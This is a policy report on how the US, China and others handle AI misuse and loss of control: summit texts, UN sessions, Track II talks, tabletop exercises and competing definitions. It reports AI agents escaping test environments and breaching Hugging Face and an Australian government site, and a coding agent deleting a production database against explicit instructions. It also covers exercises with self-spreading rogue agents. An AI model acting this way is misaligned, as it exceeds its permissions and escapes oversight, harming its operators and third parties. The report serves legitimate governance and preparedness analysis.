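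The Center for American Progress suggests that the phrase about novel considerations might leave room to deal with loss of control. An AI system that its makers can't stop is a novel consideration, but the phrase concerns each country's own regulation, so a government that took up the suggestion would be writing a domestic rule. In the same text, the ministers agreed to "preserve national sovereignty" over the governance of new technology.

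At the meeting, Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, mentioned a recent wave of attacks by uncontrolled models and called for close international coordination, according to InfoCom's *Συναίνεση του G20 σε αμερικανικό πλαίσιο για πιο ευέλικτους κανόνες ΤΝ* (2026), a Greek report. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, advised governments to regulate "practical and actual harm" rather than hypothetical harm. OpenAI's agents had already broken into the AI company Hugging Face, so escaped agents had caused the kind of harm that Huang said governments should regulate.

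The United States backed the Seoul statement and three texts that China also accepted. They compare as follows.

| Text | Who agreed | Case | Threshold | Duty to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China | Misuse; "issues of control" | None | None beyond acting "as appropriate" |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, 2024 | 27 countries and the EU, including the US but not China | Help for non-state actors with chemical or biological weapons; evasion of human oversight | Planned | None |
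| New Delhi declaration, 2026 | 87 countries and two international bodies, including the US and China | None | None | None |
| Carolina Principles, 2026 | All G20 members, including the US and China | None | None | None |

I doubt that China's reluctance to accept detail explains the decline, although the only text with precise cases is also the only one without China. China had already accepted the Bletchley wording, and the New Delhi text left out even that.

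The American position had changed as well. Joe Biden's administration signed at Seoul, but Donald Trump's has opposed international rules for AI. The hosts also had their own priorities, which for India meant wider access to AI.

### Scientists and testing institutes

The scientific part of the Seoul programme survived better than the rest. The leaders' annex encouraged cooperation among AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models. They could share information about what models can do, monitor harms and safety incidents, and build tests together. Shared tests matter for any later threshold, because institutes that measure self-copying differently will disagree about whether a model can copy itself.

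Joint tests of a model differ from joint exercises among governments, which the Seoul annex does not provide for. Testers might learn that a model can copy itself to a rented server, but they would not learn whether an official in Tokyo knows whom to call in London when it does.

The Seoul ministers also welcomed the interim edition of what became the International AI Safety Report. Its 2026 edition sorts risks into malicious use, malfunctions (including loss of control) and systemic risks, which governments can use as a starting list of cases. Some of the experts behind it find loss of control implausible, while others think it likely enough, or bad enough, to prepare for. Governments routinely plan for disasters they don't expect, so they can still write a scenario for it, but the disagreement gives reluctant governments a defensible reason to delay.

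The United Nations General Assembly has since created its own scientific panel of 40 members to give independent advice on AI, and agreed to hold sessions of a Global Dialogue on AI governance in 2026 and 2027, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. Delegates who launched the dialogue talked about economic growth, medicines, misinformation and human rights. With an agenda that wide, delegates can give less attention to the risk of an escaped AI agent.

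### The Security Council

Of the bodies discussed here, only the UN Security Council could require every state to act on a case. It did something similar in 2004 with Resolution 1540, which requires governments to keep weapons of mass destruction away from non-state actors. The Seoul ministers cited that resolution alongside their weapons case. But the United States, China, Russia, France and Britain can each veto a resolution.

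The Council first met on the risks of AI in 2023. The American delegation objected at that meeting to any use of AI for censorship or repression, while the Chinese one wanted to keep AI from turning into a "runaway horse", according to Arab News' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. The next year, the Chinese delegation in Geneva dismissed the subject of runaway AI. In a later open debate of the Council, speakers warned that misuse or weaponisation of AI, especially by armed forces, could threaten humanity's existence, according to the United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General*.

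On 23 September 2026, as American and Chinese economic officials were finishing their talks, France convened another session and invited the heads of three AI companies, who presented the most specific cases. dpa-AFX's *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns* (2026) reported that Dario Amodei of Anthropic described misuse and loss of control as the two main global risks. His example of misuse was terrorists using AI to make biological weapons, according to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control*. He used "loss of control" to mean that models might improve faster than their developers' ability to control them.

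Amodei asked the Council for narrow agreements that every state could support, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. He also wanted evaluation methods that keep up with the technology and common standards for testing models for both risks. The ban would be the easiest to agree on, but since terrorists would not be party to it, it would help against them only if it obliged governments to act at home, for instance by checking that models sold in their countries refuse to help make biological weapons. Common tests would be more useful to a planner, because they could supply the thresholds that never resulted from the Seoul summit.

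Clément Delangue of Hugging Face told the Council about an incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped their testing environment and breached his company's systems. He said Hugging Face used a Chinese AI model in its defence because comparable American tools had more restrictions, according to The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. This is relevant to scenario writers because safeguards meant to stop attackers can also hinder the people under attack, who may then turn to a tool from a rival country. Delangue himself asked for stronger international standards for monitoring and disclosing incidents.

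Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel, called the dangers "real and imminent" and argued for licensing frontier AI, according to Stanciuc's *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (2026). He also rejected the companies' claim that they are trapped in a race, saying the race comes from their own choices.

Governments answered mostly in general terms. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that "you cannot govern technology you do not understand" and wanted countries to share good practice without building a global regulatory scheme. Jean-Noël Barrot, the French foreign minister, had much the same worry but reached the opposite conclusion. According to Xinhua, he said AI should not develop faster than people's ability to understand, assess and control its risks, and he urged states to write common rules through the UN. When understanding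 lags, governments can hold back either the rules or the technology until it catches up, and Kratsios explicitly rejected holding back the technology.

The Chinese ambassador, Fu Cong, called for better emergency response and cross-border cooperation. This was the closest any major power came to discussing a protocol, but the published accounts of his speech give no example of an emergency. The session ended without an agreement or a common limit on the pace of development, according to the Polish RMF24 report *Bez porozumienia ws. AI na szczycie ONZ*.

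### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

China has also built a forum, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which the Center for American Progress describes as Beijing's answer to Pax Silica, an American initiative on AI supply chains. At its launch, Xi Jinping asked countries to take AI's "inherent and secondary risks" seriously and to ensure that AI is "always under human control". He later used nearly the same words with Trump in Shenzhen. The quoted remarks don't describe a specific case of misuse or loss of control, and nobody could use the aim of "always" keeping control as a trigger for action.

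Xi's other main point at the launch was openness, which many observers took to mean open-weight models. The two points are in tension because nobody can withdraw such a model once it is released, as a Bletchley roundtable led by Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences had warned. If a Chinese developer released a dangerous one, Beijing could not restore human control over the copies abroad. Some experts thought Xi's speech hinted that China might restrict open releases for security reasons, but he announced no such limit.

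### What other governments want

States outside the two leading AI powers want different things from these talks. India and many other participants in New Delhi wanted access. They hoped middle powers could shape AI and keep its benefits from going mainly to a handful of American and Chinese companies, according to Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026). Wider access is in tension with the misuse case that Scott Bessent raised in May, because a model that spreads to more countries is harder to keep from criminals and terrorists.

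Britain's foreign secretary, Miliband, told the Security Council that governments must make AI companies transparent and get better at guarding against AI accidents. France wants a say in how fast AI is developed, and the EU wants coordination against attacks by uncontrolled models.

Russia's deputy ambassador agreed at the Council that people must control AI, but said that each state should decide on its own controls. He would accept international dialogue if it were between governments and by consensus, which would let Russia block any decision. Russia does not seem to have been part of the Shenzhen understanding on military AI. Sputnik's *Trump, Xi Agree AI Should Not Be Allowed to Decide* (2026), from a Russian state outlet, attributes the understanding to Trump and Xi alone and mentions Russia only as a member of the wider Asia-Pacific forum.

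Australia has the most practical interest, because it has already been a victim. On the day of the Council session, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told reporters in New York that an OpenAI agent had got into a government website in June and opened files that were not public. The site held statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. Australia had by then joined the Bletchley, Seoul, New Delhi and Chapel Hill texts, but none of them required the United States to warn it about an American company's agent. The channel that the United States and China announced two days after the session would not have required a warning either, because Australia is not a party to it.

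## Which cases have experts rehearsed in unofficial talks and exercises?

Experts and former officials have rehearsed some cases in full, with casualty figures, deadlines and people acting as cabinet ministers, whereas officials have mostly described each of their cases in only a phrase. The rehearsed cases include an algorithm that kills a pilot, AI agents that nobody controls, a virus designed with AI and a national AI model that criminals exploit. Americans and Chinese have rarely rehearsed the same case together.

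### What unofficial talks can do

In May 2024, around the time of the official talks in Geneva, Americans and Chinese with close government ties met in Thailand. DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* draws on interviews with two of the Americans: Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, and a former senior official who asked not to be named.

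Unofficial talks let people speak without committing their governments, and they can begin before there is an official position to defend. Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) says that the think tank's own dialogue with Tsinghua University has explored new issues before governments had fully developed their views. It attributes the dialogue's survival to mutual interest rather than mutual trust.

Participants pass on what they learn to governments mainly through personal contacts. The American team met Pentagon officials before leaving for Thailand and planned to see them again afterwards. The unnamed official talked of briefing old colleagues over a beer and hoped the Chinese did the same. The official also assumed that somebody at every meeting was collecting information on the Americans, and didn't mind, because a report sent through Chinese intelligence would arrive faster. These contacts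 depend on the old colleagues keeping their jobs, and a change of administration can remove many of them at once.

Several such series exist. Singer (2026), of the Carnegie Endowment, convenes talks of his own between American and Chinese AI experts.

### A pilot killed by an algorithm

The unnamed official described a role-play from an earlier round of the Thailand series. One country's weapon hits a plane and kills a pilot from another country. The country that owns the weapon then has to show that it did not intend the attack and that the algorithm made a mistake. The organisers called the countries Green-Land and Blue-Land to avoid naming the United States and China.

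The official said the players quickly concluded that nobody would believe either government's claim that a death was accidental, because relations between the United States and China are so tense. A government could make the claim credible only by working on safety standards and openness about its systems before anything went wrong. According to the official, this was an eye-opener for the Chinese participants, who had preferred to discuss broad principles.

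The group then discussed who would investigate. Neither country is likely to let the other's inspectors lead an inquiry into its armed forces, so the participants worked on shared standards for a country investigating itself. The standards would apply after a death or the loss of a major asset, such as a tank or ship. Investigators would have to find the cause, and the weapon would stay out of service until the problem was fixed. The Americans went to Thailand hoping to finalise these standards.

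Other sessions went less smoothly. In a discussion of acceptable error rates, a Chinese official suggested a "75% safety level" and asked whether that would mean one dead American. The American who told the story was not sure whether the official was joking.

DefenseScoop's only source for the role-play is this American, who gave no date or number of players, and there is no Chinese account of it. The claim that the role-play changed Chinese minds is therefore weakly supported. The main finding is more reliable because it hardly depends on the plot. The same problem arose in the hospital case, and a message sent through an incident channel will be of little use unless the sender can back it up.

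### The Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue

The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy started their dialogue on AI and national security in October 2019. They had held 14 rounds by June 2026, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026). The participants have produced glossaries of AI terms and two joint papers. In each paper, an American sets out an argument, and members of both delegations reply.

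The first paper, Sisson's *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, divides an AI-powered crisis into four phases: initiation, action, effect and response. For example, software mistakes a fishing boat for a warship (initiation), a drone fires on it (action), the crew die (effect) and their government sends its navy (response). The initiation here is a technical failure, which may be an error that engineers can identify, an error they can't, or natural interference with a signal. In other cases, it can be a government's deliberate, accidental or unauthorised use of the system. Other states see only the action, so they can't observe the initiation, which is where an accident differs from an attack. The pilot's case is an example of this general problem.

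Sisson offers three ways to rank the dangers so that governments can agree on which to tackle first:

- **Risk** is the probability of a crisis multiplied by the seriousness of its effects. Nobody has a widely accepted method for estimating the probability.
- **Volume** is the number of foreseeable scenarios in which a type of system, such as surveillance or command and control, could cause a crisis. The count will be incomplete because some scenarios are unforeseeable.
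- **Maturity** is how soon a military could put the system into use. This relies on predictions about product development, which analysts must keep updating.

The methods can produce different agendas. A system that launches nuclear missiles by itself would rank very high on seriousness but low on maturity if no military is close to fielding one. A surveillance drone might rank the other way round. Sisson sees no basis for trusting one method over the others. Sun Chenghao prefers a mixture in which governments start with systems near deployment and monitor the rest, because an immature technology may suddenly come into use.

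Even Sun's mixture depends on knowing what the other military has. Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon policy chief, points out in his reply that the same AI software may run on both military and civilian networks. An observer can hardly tell a drone that uses AI from one that doesn't. A ranking by maturity would therefore rest largely on what each government chose to admit. Kahl suggests standard procedures for communicating when an AI-enabled platform does something unintended, and a shared list of incident types. He also wants agreed ways of verifying text and voices, so that nobody can use AI to fake a call in a crisis.

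Sisson deliberately included almost no cases in the paper because she wanted to discourage "descriptions of events (actual and imagined)" and get the participants to discuss concepts and values. But the official who described the pilot role-play thought principles were of little help until somebody tried them on a case. Concepts may well help two governments choose what to prepare for, but a ranking can't show whether an officer in Beijing would believe a call from Washington.

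The second paper, Chan's *AI risks from non-state actors*, is more concrete. It lists ways in which criminals and terrorists could use AI, such as attacks on a bank or utility that are hard to shut down, deepfakes of political leaders, cheap autonomous drones and biological weapons. In its most useful case for planners, a group attacks one country and makes the attack appear to come from the other, and the two governments use an emergency channel to clarify the source before they escalate.

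Chan's case would test the channel more than he acknowledges, because the government that receives the denial must decide whether to believe it, just as the pilot's government had to. His other proposals would help a little. If the two countries had already been sharing information about people who try to misuse AI models, they might recognise the attacker's methods.

The Chinese experts who replied accept that the threat is real but differ over how to approach it. Qi Haotian argues that the danger comes from combinations, such as a biological design tool and a badly supervised laboratory, so a scenario about the tool alone would miss part of the danger. Zheng Lefeng doubts that planning between two governments is enough, because attackers will use whichever AI system has the weakest rules, wherever it is.

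### Red lines and a visit to China

Scientists have also tried naming things that no AI system should do. Participants in the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western researchers, agreed on five such red lines in Beijing in March 2024. The signatories, who included Yoshua Bengio and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao, wrote that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance, or take actions that unduly increase its own power. They also wrote that no system should substantially help people design weapons of mass destruction, carry out seriously harmful cyberattacks by itself, or be able to mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could cross the other lines.

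These lines are closer to triggers than anything in the Brookings-Tsinghua papers, because testers could check for most of them. But they are not binding, and a government that found a system had crossed one would have no duty to tell other governments.

Three American specialists discussed loss of control in Shanghai and Beijing in late April 2026, shortly before Trump's visit. *Ahead of Beijing* (Kelly, Beall and Elmgren, 2026) describes their six days of conference talks and private discussions with researchers, officials and company representatives. Mark Beall, a former Pentagon AI official, drew on Western and Confucian sources to make a philosophical case for restraint. Karson Elmgren explained technical ways to monitor AI systems too complex for people to supervise alone. Steven Kelly, a former FBI agent and White House official, presented a method for spotting early warning signs.

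The three did not run an exercise. They came home convinced there was a basis for structured dialogue, but they do not report what any Chinese counterpart said or which cases anyone accepted. Their account is evidence of little more than Chinese specialists' willingness to discuss loss of control with Americans in 2026.

### RAND's rogue agents

Girven, of the research organisation RAND, reports that RAND ran 52 exercises on AGI crises in about a year, using nine scenarios, and describes their aim as "not prediction but preparedness". Each exercise lasts two hours and has two turns, and the situation usually gets worse in the second.

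*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a loss-of-control exercise, held over two months starting in spring 2025. The players acted as the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the group of senior officials that advises the president in a crisis. The facilitator played the national security adviser.

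In the first turn, a cyberattack hits self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States. Twenty-six people are dead in Los Angeles, and other countries report similar attacks. The players have to recommend a response without knowing who is responsible. Their preferred responses depended almost entirely on whom they suspected:

- If China had done it, the attack was an act of war. The players wanted an assertive response that would also forestall Chinese action elsewhere, for instance in the Taiwan Strait.
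- If terrorists had done it, the United States would need a broad coalition, preferably with China in it.
- If a rogue AI agent had done it, the United States would need China's help quickly to lock down networks and stop the agent from spreading.

The players saw these as mutually exclusive, since Washington could hardly mobilise against China around Taiwan while asking Beijing for close cooperation. They found some steps that made sense whoever was to blame, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, and isolating data centres that might be compromised. But they feared further attacks, and said that not knowing whether more were coming would push them toward more aggressive action.

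In the second turn, a week later, the players learn that AI agents carried out the attack. Nobody controls the agents, which are spreading through networks worldwide and have started taking over factories. The agents do not communicate, and nobody knows their goals. In all four runs, the players looked for ways to counterattack, from cutting off a data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics.

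The players did not know who the culprit was, which machines the government could shut down, which infrastructure to disconnect first, or how much economic damage these steps would do. They also had no reliable way to find out who owned an AI agent or whether its attack was accidental.

Players in all four runs wanted a back channel to China about rogue agents, set up before any crisis. They asked for it in connection with the second turn, when everyone knows that China is innocent. It would arguably matter more in the first turn, when Washington suspects China and has the least reason to believe Beijing. One group noted that the agents would probably have compromised much of the world's telecommunications. An incident channel that runs over ordinary networks might therefore fail in such a crisis.

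Analysts from RAND and other organisations filled 33 of the 50 places across the four runs, and one run had only one current or former official. The players were therefore not a cross-section of the American government. No Chinese players took part, so the exercise offers no evidence about how the Chinese government would act.

RAND's first published scenario in the series is closer to AGI in the strict sense. The crisis in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) is also a step toward a future transformed by AI. In Girven's summary, China announces a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within twelve months, while an American company claims to have reached it already and asks Washington for immediate support. Across six runs, the players needed a credible way to check technical claims, which is hard without an agreed definition of AGI.

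### Exercises on misuse

The misuse exercises mostly concern disease and cyberattacks. *Safeguarding Against Global Catastrophe* (Severance, O'Prey and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise that the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a Washington non-profit, held with the Munich Security Conference in February 2025. Unusually, it included participants from China, among them Xiao Qian and Brian Tse, the founder of the consultancy Concordia AI. The 14 players also included former American officials and executives from a company that makes synthetic DNA.

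The scenario begins on 15 July 2026 with an outbreak in the invented country of Ankovia. The virus resembles one that usually causes mild illness in children, but it attacks the nervous system and shows signs of genetic engineering. By the second stage, four weeks later, investigators have traced the virus to KILL-9, an extremist group that posed as a biotechnology start-up and used AI tools to design it. A year after that, more than 60 million people have died.

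The players then played members of an international commission of inquiry, who had to judge measures against future misuse by their effectiveness, their feasibility and how much they would hold back science. They preferred managed access, under which people must show a legitimate purpose before using the most powerful biological design tools. They had more doubts about tools with built-in screening, which one participant said "aren't very good".

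Participants agreed that AI was lowering the barriers to biological weapons but disagreed about how much. Some thought the need for physical materials and hands-on laboratory skill would still stop many attackers. Participants also saw a need for an official international forum on these risks. But nobody had to decide during the outbreak whether to warn another government or when to name a suspect, so the exercise is more useful for planning prevention than for drafting a protocol.

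In RAND's biological scenario, a virus generated with AI escapes by accident and causes a pandemic, while several states and other groups race to obtain similar weapons. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports ten runs of the scenario with 119 participants. The players' recommendations depended partly on where the thresholds for escalation and deterrence might lie. They also weighed whether to restrict AI models or concentrate on particular dangerous groups. Their top request was better biological surveillance and early warning.

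*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three exercises with European officials, one each in Germany, the Netherlands and France. RAND Europe developed them with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian research institute. In each exercise, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members whose government had funded and publicly backed FlowGPT, an AI model that criminals were using for cyberattacks on a huge scale. In the second turn, a competitor released an equally capable open-weight model with few safeguards, and the government lost what leverage it had through FlowGPT's developer.

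The officials had not agreed on when a wave of cyberattacks becomes a national crisis, so they spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it. They also had no independent way to assess the model and had to rely on what its developer chose to tell them. Acting against the developer would have meant admitting their own mistake. They discussed whether to share intelligence about the threat only with trusted allies or more widely, even with potential adversaries, and found that international negotiation was too slow to help.

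This is closer to the situation most countries would be in than the American exercises are. A government cannot decide whether to warn its neighbours if it does not know whether it has a crisis.

### Proposals to rehearse together

Chinese specialists have proposed joint exercises several times. Qi lists "joint scenario-based discussions" in Track II among the first steps the two countries could take against misuse. Sun, in his reply to Sisson, recommends joint crisis simulations to increase transparency and reduce suspicion. He suggests unintended escalation along a land border or in disputed waters as a scenario.

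Xiao's proposal for "joint or parallel" exercises on AI risks is the most flexible. According to aisafetychina, she considers a sweeping framework for cooperation unrealistic and wants narrow work where the two countries' interests overlap. She does not explain "parallel", but presumably each country would run the same scenario at home and the two would compare some of the results. Officials would then not have to reveal their procedures in front of a rival, though they would also lose the chance to find out whether the rival believes them.

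Serving American and Chinese officials are not known to have held a joint exercise on an AI incident. The hospital case would suit a first exercise because neither country would have to reveal a weapon.

### Do exercises show more than their designers put in?

One objection to all this evidence is that the designers decide what the players will find. RAND's team deliberately emphasised loss of control in the robot scenario, and the second briefing told the players that AI agents were responsible, so it is unsurprising that they then wanted help against AI agents. NTI works to reduce biological threats, and it wrote a scenario in which a biological attack succeeds. Both organisations list Open Philanthropy, a funder concerned with catastrophic risks, among their supporters, though RAND says its donors have no influence over findings.

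The objection is strongest against general lessons about how the world works. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games of Intelligence Rising, an exercise about possible AI futures, run over four years. It concludes that races to build AI are destabilising and that international cooperation is crucial. These conclusions may be right, but the rules partly determine how dangerous a race is in the game, and the people who drew the conclusions also ran the games.

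The objection has less force against a missing procedure. If ministers cannot say when cyberattacks amount to a national crisis, they would have the same trouble with another model and another attacker. The plot only has to be plausible enough to make somebody ask. Difficulties over thresholds came up in both the European sessions and RAND's biological scenario, with different players and threats. (RAND had a hand in both, so the agreement is less independent than it looks.)

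A procedure that players report as missing may in fact exist. A think-tank analyst playing the defence secretary, for example, may not know about a secret plan that the real secretary has. *AI National Security Scenarios*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, reports on a full-day exercise in 2025 that Canada's Privy Council Office co-hosted. Serving officials from such an office are better placed to check afterwards whether the reported gaps are real, though the report describes its findings as preliminary.

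On balance, the exercises are decent evidence about what governments should check in their own countries, but almost none about how likely any of these crises is. Smith and colleagues propose giving players in later runs some of what earlier players lacked, such as the ability to attribute the attack quickly, to see whether it changes how they respond.

### Has any of this reached official texts?

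The boldest claim about the influence of unofficial talks comes from a participant in the Thailand talks, who told DefenseScoop that AI probably would not have been among the deliverables of the November 2023 summit without Track II. The participant said officials in both countries first had to become comfortable enough with the subject to recommend it to their leaders. The claim is plausible, but the participant was anonymous and had an interest in such talks succeeding, and no official has confirmed it.

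The evidence that unofficial talks produced the Lima statement on nuclear weapons is no stronger. The timing fits, since Shanahan named AI in nuclear command as a subject for unofficial dialogue six months before Biden and Xi agreed to the statement. But the American government had already adopted human control as policy in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, and aisafetychina credits the official talks in Geneva with producing the agreement. Sun, who takes part in the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue, describes the Lima consensus in Xiao and colleagues without claiming credit for it. Unofficial talks may have made the agreement easier to reach, but nobody has shown that they supplied its text, which would take a negotiator's account or an early draft.

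The Seoul Ministerial Statement of May 2024 is a closer match in wording. In it, ministers worried about models that copy and adapt themselves without explicit human approval, two months after the scientists in Beijing had drawn a red line in nearly the same words. The ministers may have borrowed the wording directly, or both groups may have used common vocabulary, since AI safety researchers were already testing models for self-copying. China did not sign the Seoul statement, although Chinese scientists had signed the red lines.

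Experts had also called for a channel similar to the incident channel of September 2026. Chan proposed a hotline, and Xiao proposed a way to communicate about incidents. Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* recommended a standing dialogue informed by the two countries' existing arrangement for discussing military encounters at sea. But Xi already seemed to want an emergency channel in 2023, so the experts may have been developing an idea that the governments already had. The experts also proposed joint exercises, which would show whether such a channel works, but the published terms of the September agreement do not mention them.

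## What do the United States and China each mean by "loss of control"?

When an official reports a "loss of control" through the incident channel, the official receiving the report needs to have the same kind of event in mind. There is little reason to expect this yet, because the two governments did not define the term in what they published about the channel, and specialists disagree about its meaning both within and between the two countries.

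The best sources for comparing the two countries' usage are two glossaries that American and Chinese participants in the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue wrote separately. Neither is official, and the American one, Brookings (2024), notes that official policy will override its definitions. The Chinese entry on loss of control, in Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), is the work of one scholar, Li Qiang, who directs the Military Law Institute at the China University of Political Science and Law. Progress has been slow. In Munich in February 2025, the delegations proposed 20 terms and exchanged definitions of nine, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025).

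### The two definitions

The American experts define loss of control as a situation in which people are "unable to direct or oversee an AI system". They say it could result from misalignment, in which the system pursues aims its makers did not intend, or from the system's ability to deceive people, improve itself or copy itself.

Li says that Chinese literature has no established definition of *shikong* (失控), or loss of control, for AI. In general Chinese usage, the word simply means the opposite of control. Building on this, he defines a system as out of control if it "fails to operate in accordance with human-intended objectives", or if people cannot exercise "effective oversight and intervention" over it.

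The second part of Li's definition is close to the American one, but the first is much wider. The American definition counts misalignment only if it leaves people unable to direct or oversee the system, whereas the first part of Li's covers any departure from what people wanted, even if somebody can stop the system at once. Read literally, it would count a translation program garbling a contract as a loss of control, even if the user noticed and closed the program. Li can hardly have meant that, but he sets no minimum for the harm or for the difficulty of stopping the system.

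The American experts' definition also has a gap, because it does not specify how long people must be unable to control a system. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, mention a coding system that deleted a company's production database after a user had explicitly told it to change nothing. This is a loss of control under the first part of Li's definition. It is less clear whether it counts under the American definition, since the user failed to direct the system at that moment but could presumably have taken away its access a minute later.

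"Oversee" is also ambiguous. "Unable to oversee" might mean that a company could not watch an AI agent even if it tried, which would cover few incidents. If it only means that nobody was watching, it would include much ordinary business, because a company that runs thousands of agents does not watch each of them.

### Why terrorists come under "loss of control"

After his general definition, Li lists two specific kinds of loss of control. In "behavioural loss of control", an agent leaves its intended course and causes unpredictable physical consequences. The second is loss of control over the knowledge and capabilities of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. Li takes this second kind from China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, a set of guidelines from 2025. The framework warns that models absorb basic weapons science during training, and that extremists or terrorists could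 use the models to learn how to design and make such weapons.

English-speaking specialists would call this misuse, because the model may be doing exactly what its user asks and its developer may be able to switch it off at any time. The Chinese heading makes more sense if it refers to losing control of knowledge, rather than of the machine, as in the American definition. The Chinese weapons entry warns that existing controls on that knowledge would stop working. English also allows both senses, as when a driver loses control of a car or a government loses control of its secrets.

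The measures that Li quotes from the framework confirm that the overlap is deliberate. To address loss-of-control risks, the framework calls for tighter rules on how people use AI in weapons-related fields, "so as to prevent misuse". It mentions misuse explicitly and treats preventing it as part of preventing loss of control.

Translation errors can also cause misunderstanding. The English version of Li's entry describes what terrorists might do "without insufficient management" of the models, which is the opposite of the Chinese meaning. A reader with time to think will work out what the translator meant, but an official reading an urgent message might not.

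If Beijing warned Washington of a "loss of control" involving chemical weapons, the Americans might look for a runaway AI system and ask which computers to shut down. But the actual problem might be a person with instructions for making the weapons, whom the police need to identify. In RAND's robot exercise, players chose very different responses depending on whether they suspected terrorists or a rogue AI agent, so confusing the two could lead to the wrong response.

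Chinese speakers can distinguish loss of control from misuse. Xi Jinping did so in July 2026, when he called for measures "to forestall loss of control" and also for laws and warning systems to prevent "abuses and malicious use". Both quotations come from *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection of Chinese statements compiled by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group. The broad heading is therefore a drafting choice in one document, which Li followed. Other Chinese officials may or may not follow it.

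### What Framework 2.0 adds

Framework 2.0 is China's closest thing to an official account of loss of control. Two bodies under the Cyberspace Administration of China, the main internet regulator, released it in September 2025, with contributions from leading laboratories, universities and companies, including Alibaba and Huawei. It is not binding, but Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, point out that the first version quickly led to technical standards. They think the drafters wrote mainly for Chinese ministries, standards bodies and developers. If so, it is better evidence of what Chinese specialists believe than a text for foreign diplomats would be.

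The first version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, from September 2024, already contained a loss-of-control scenario. It said the possibility could not be ruled out that a future AI system would obtain outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, and so compete with people for control. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* places this among the first version's "derivative" risks, alongside job losses, data centres' electricity use and reduced creativity among students.

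A year later, the drafters took loss of control more seriously. They added a principle of preventing it, and in their new scenario the system's intelligence makes a sudden and unexpected "leap" before it seeks resources and power. An expert commentary on the regulator's website referred to "AI breaking loose" and risks to human survival, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. China Daily (2025) reported that Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, in another commentary on the site, called the new aim of keeping technology under human control a "major leap".

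The drafters want people to keep the final decision at critical stages, and they suggest "circuit breakers" and "one-click control" for extreme situations. Such a switch would not stop a system that had already copied itself to other computers, which is what happens in their scenario.

Li offers the scenario as a reference for his definition, but the scenario is far narrower than the definition. It concerns a future system that is self-aware and wants power. An agent could break into a hospital to use its computers for a task without being self-aware or wanting power. Self-awareness is a particularly bad test for an incident because nobody knows how to establish it and a program can copy itself without it.

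Chinese regulators have since turned to more ordinary failures. In May 2026 the internet regulator, the economic planning agency and the industry ministry named "operational loss of control" as a security risk for AI agents, according to Outlook India's *AI 'Breaking Loose'*. Developers must get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour. On 1 September Wang Lihong, a senior official at the internet regulator, called for particular vigilance over frontier models that escape test environments and attack real systems. That scenario is close to the hospital case, and the warning is the best evidence that Chinese officials would take such an incident seriously even if the AI were not trying to take over the world.

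### Whose control?

Chinese policy documents have long called for AI to be "controllable" (可控). Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies explains in DigiChina's *Forum* that the word can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. As far as she knows, Xi first applied "loss of control" specifically to AI in a speech in July 2026. She thinks he probably meant systems that misbehave, but she finds it unclear whether China's leaders worry about misalignment in the way that safety researchers abroad do. An essay in the Communist Party's main theory journal, published the day before the speech, suggested a wider idea of human control that includes preserving people's own judgement and power.

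The political meaning could cause trouble in a channel for reporting incidents. According to China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025), standards that the internet regulator issued in March 2025 in the name of AI safety also serve the Party's control of information. A censor would consider a chatbot that discusses a forbidden subject to be out of control. No American official would expect a call about such a chatbot, and Beijing would probably not want to make one. Sheehan and Singer see the two meanings as linked, because an AI system that escapes human control also escapes the Party's control.

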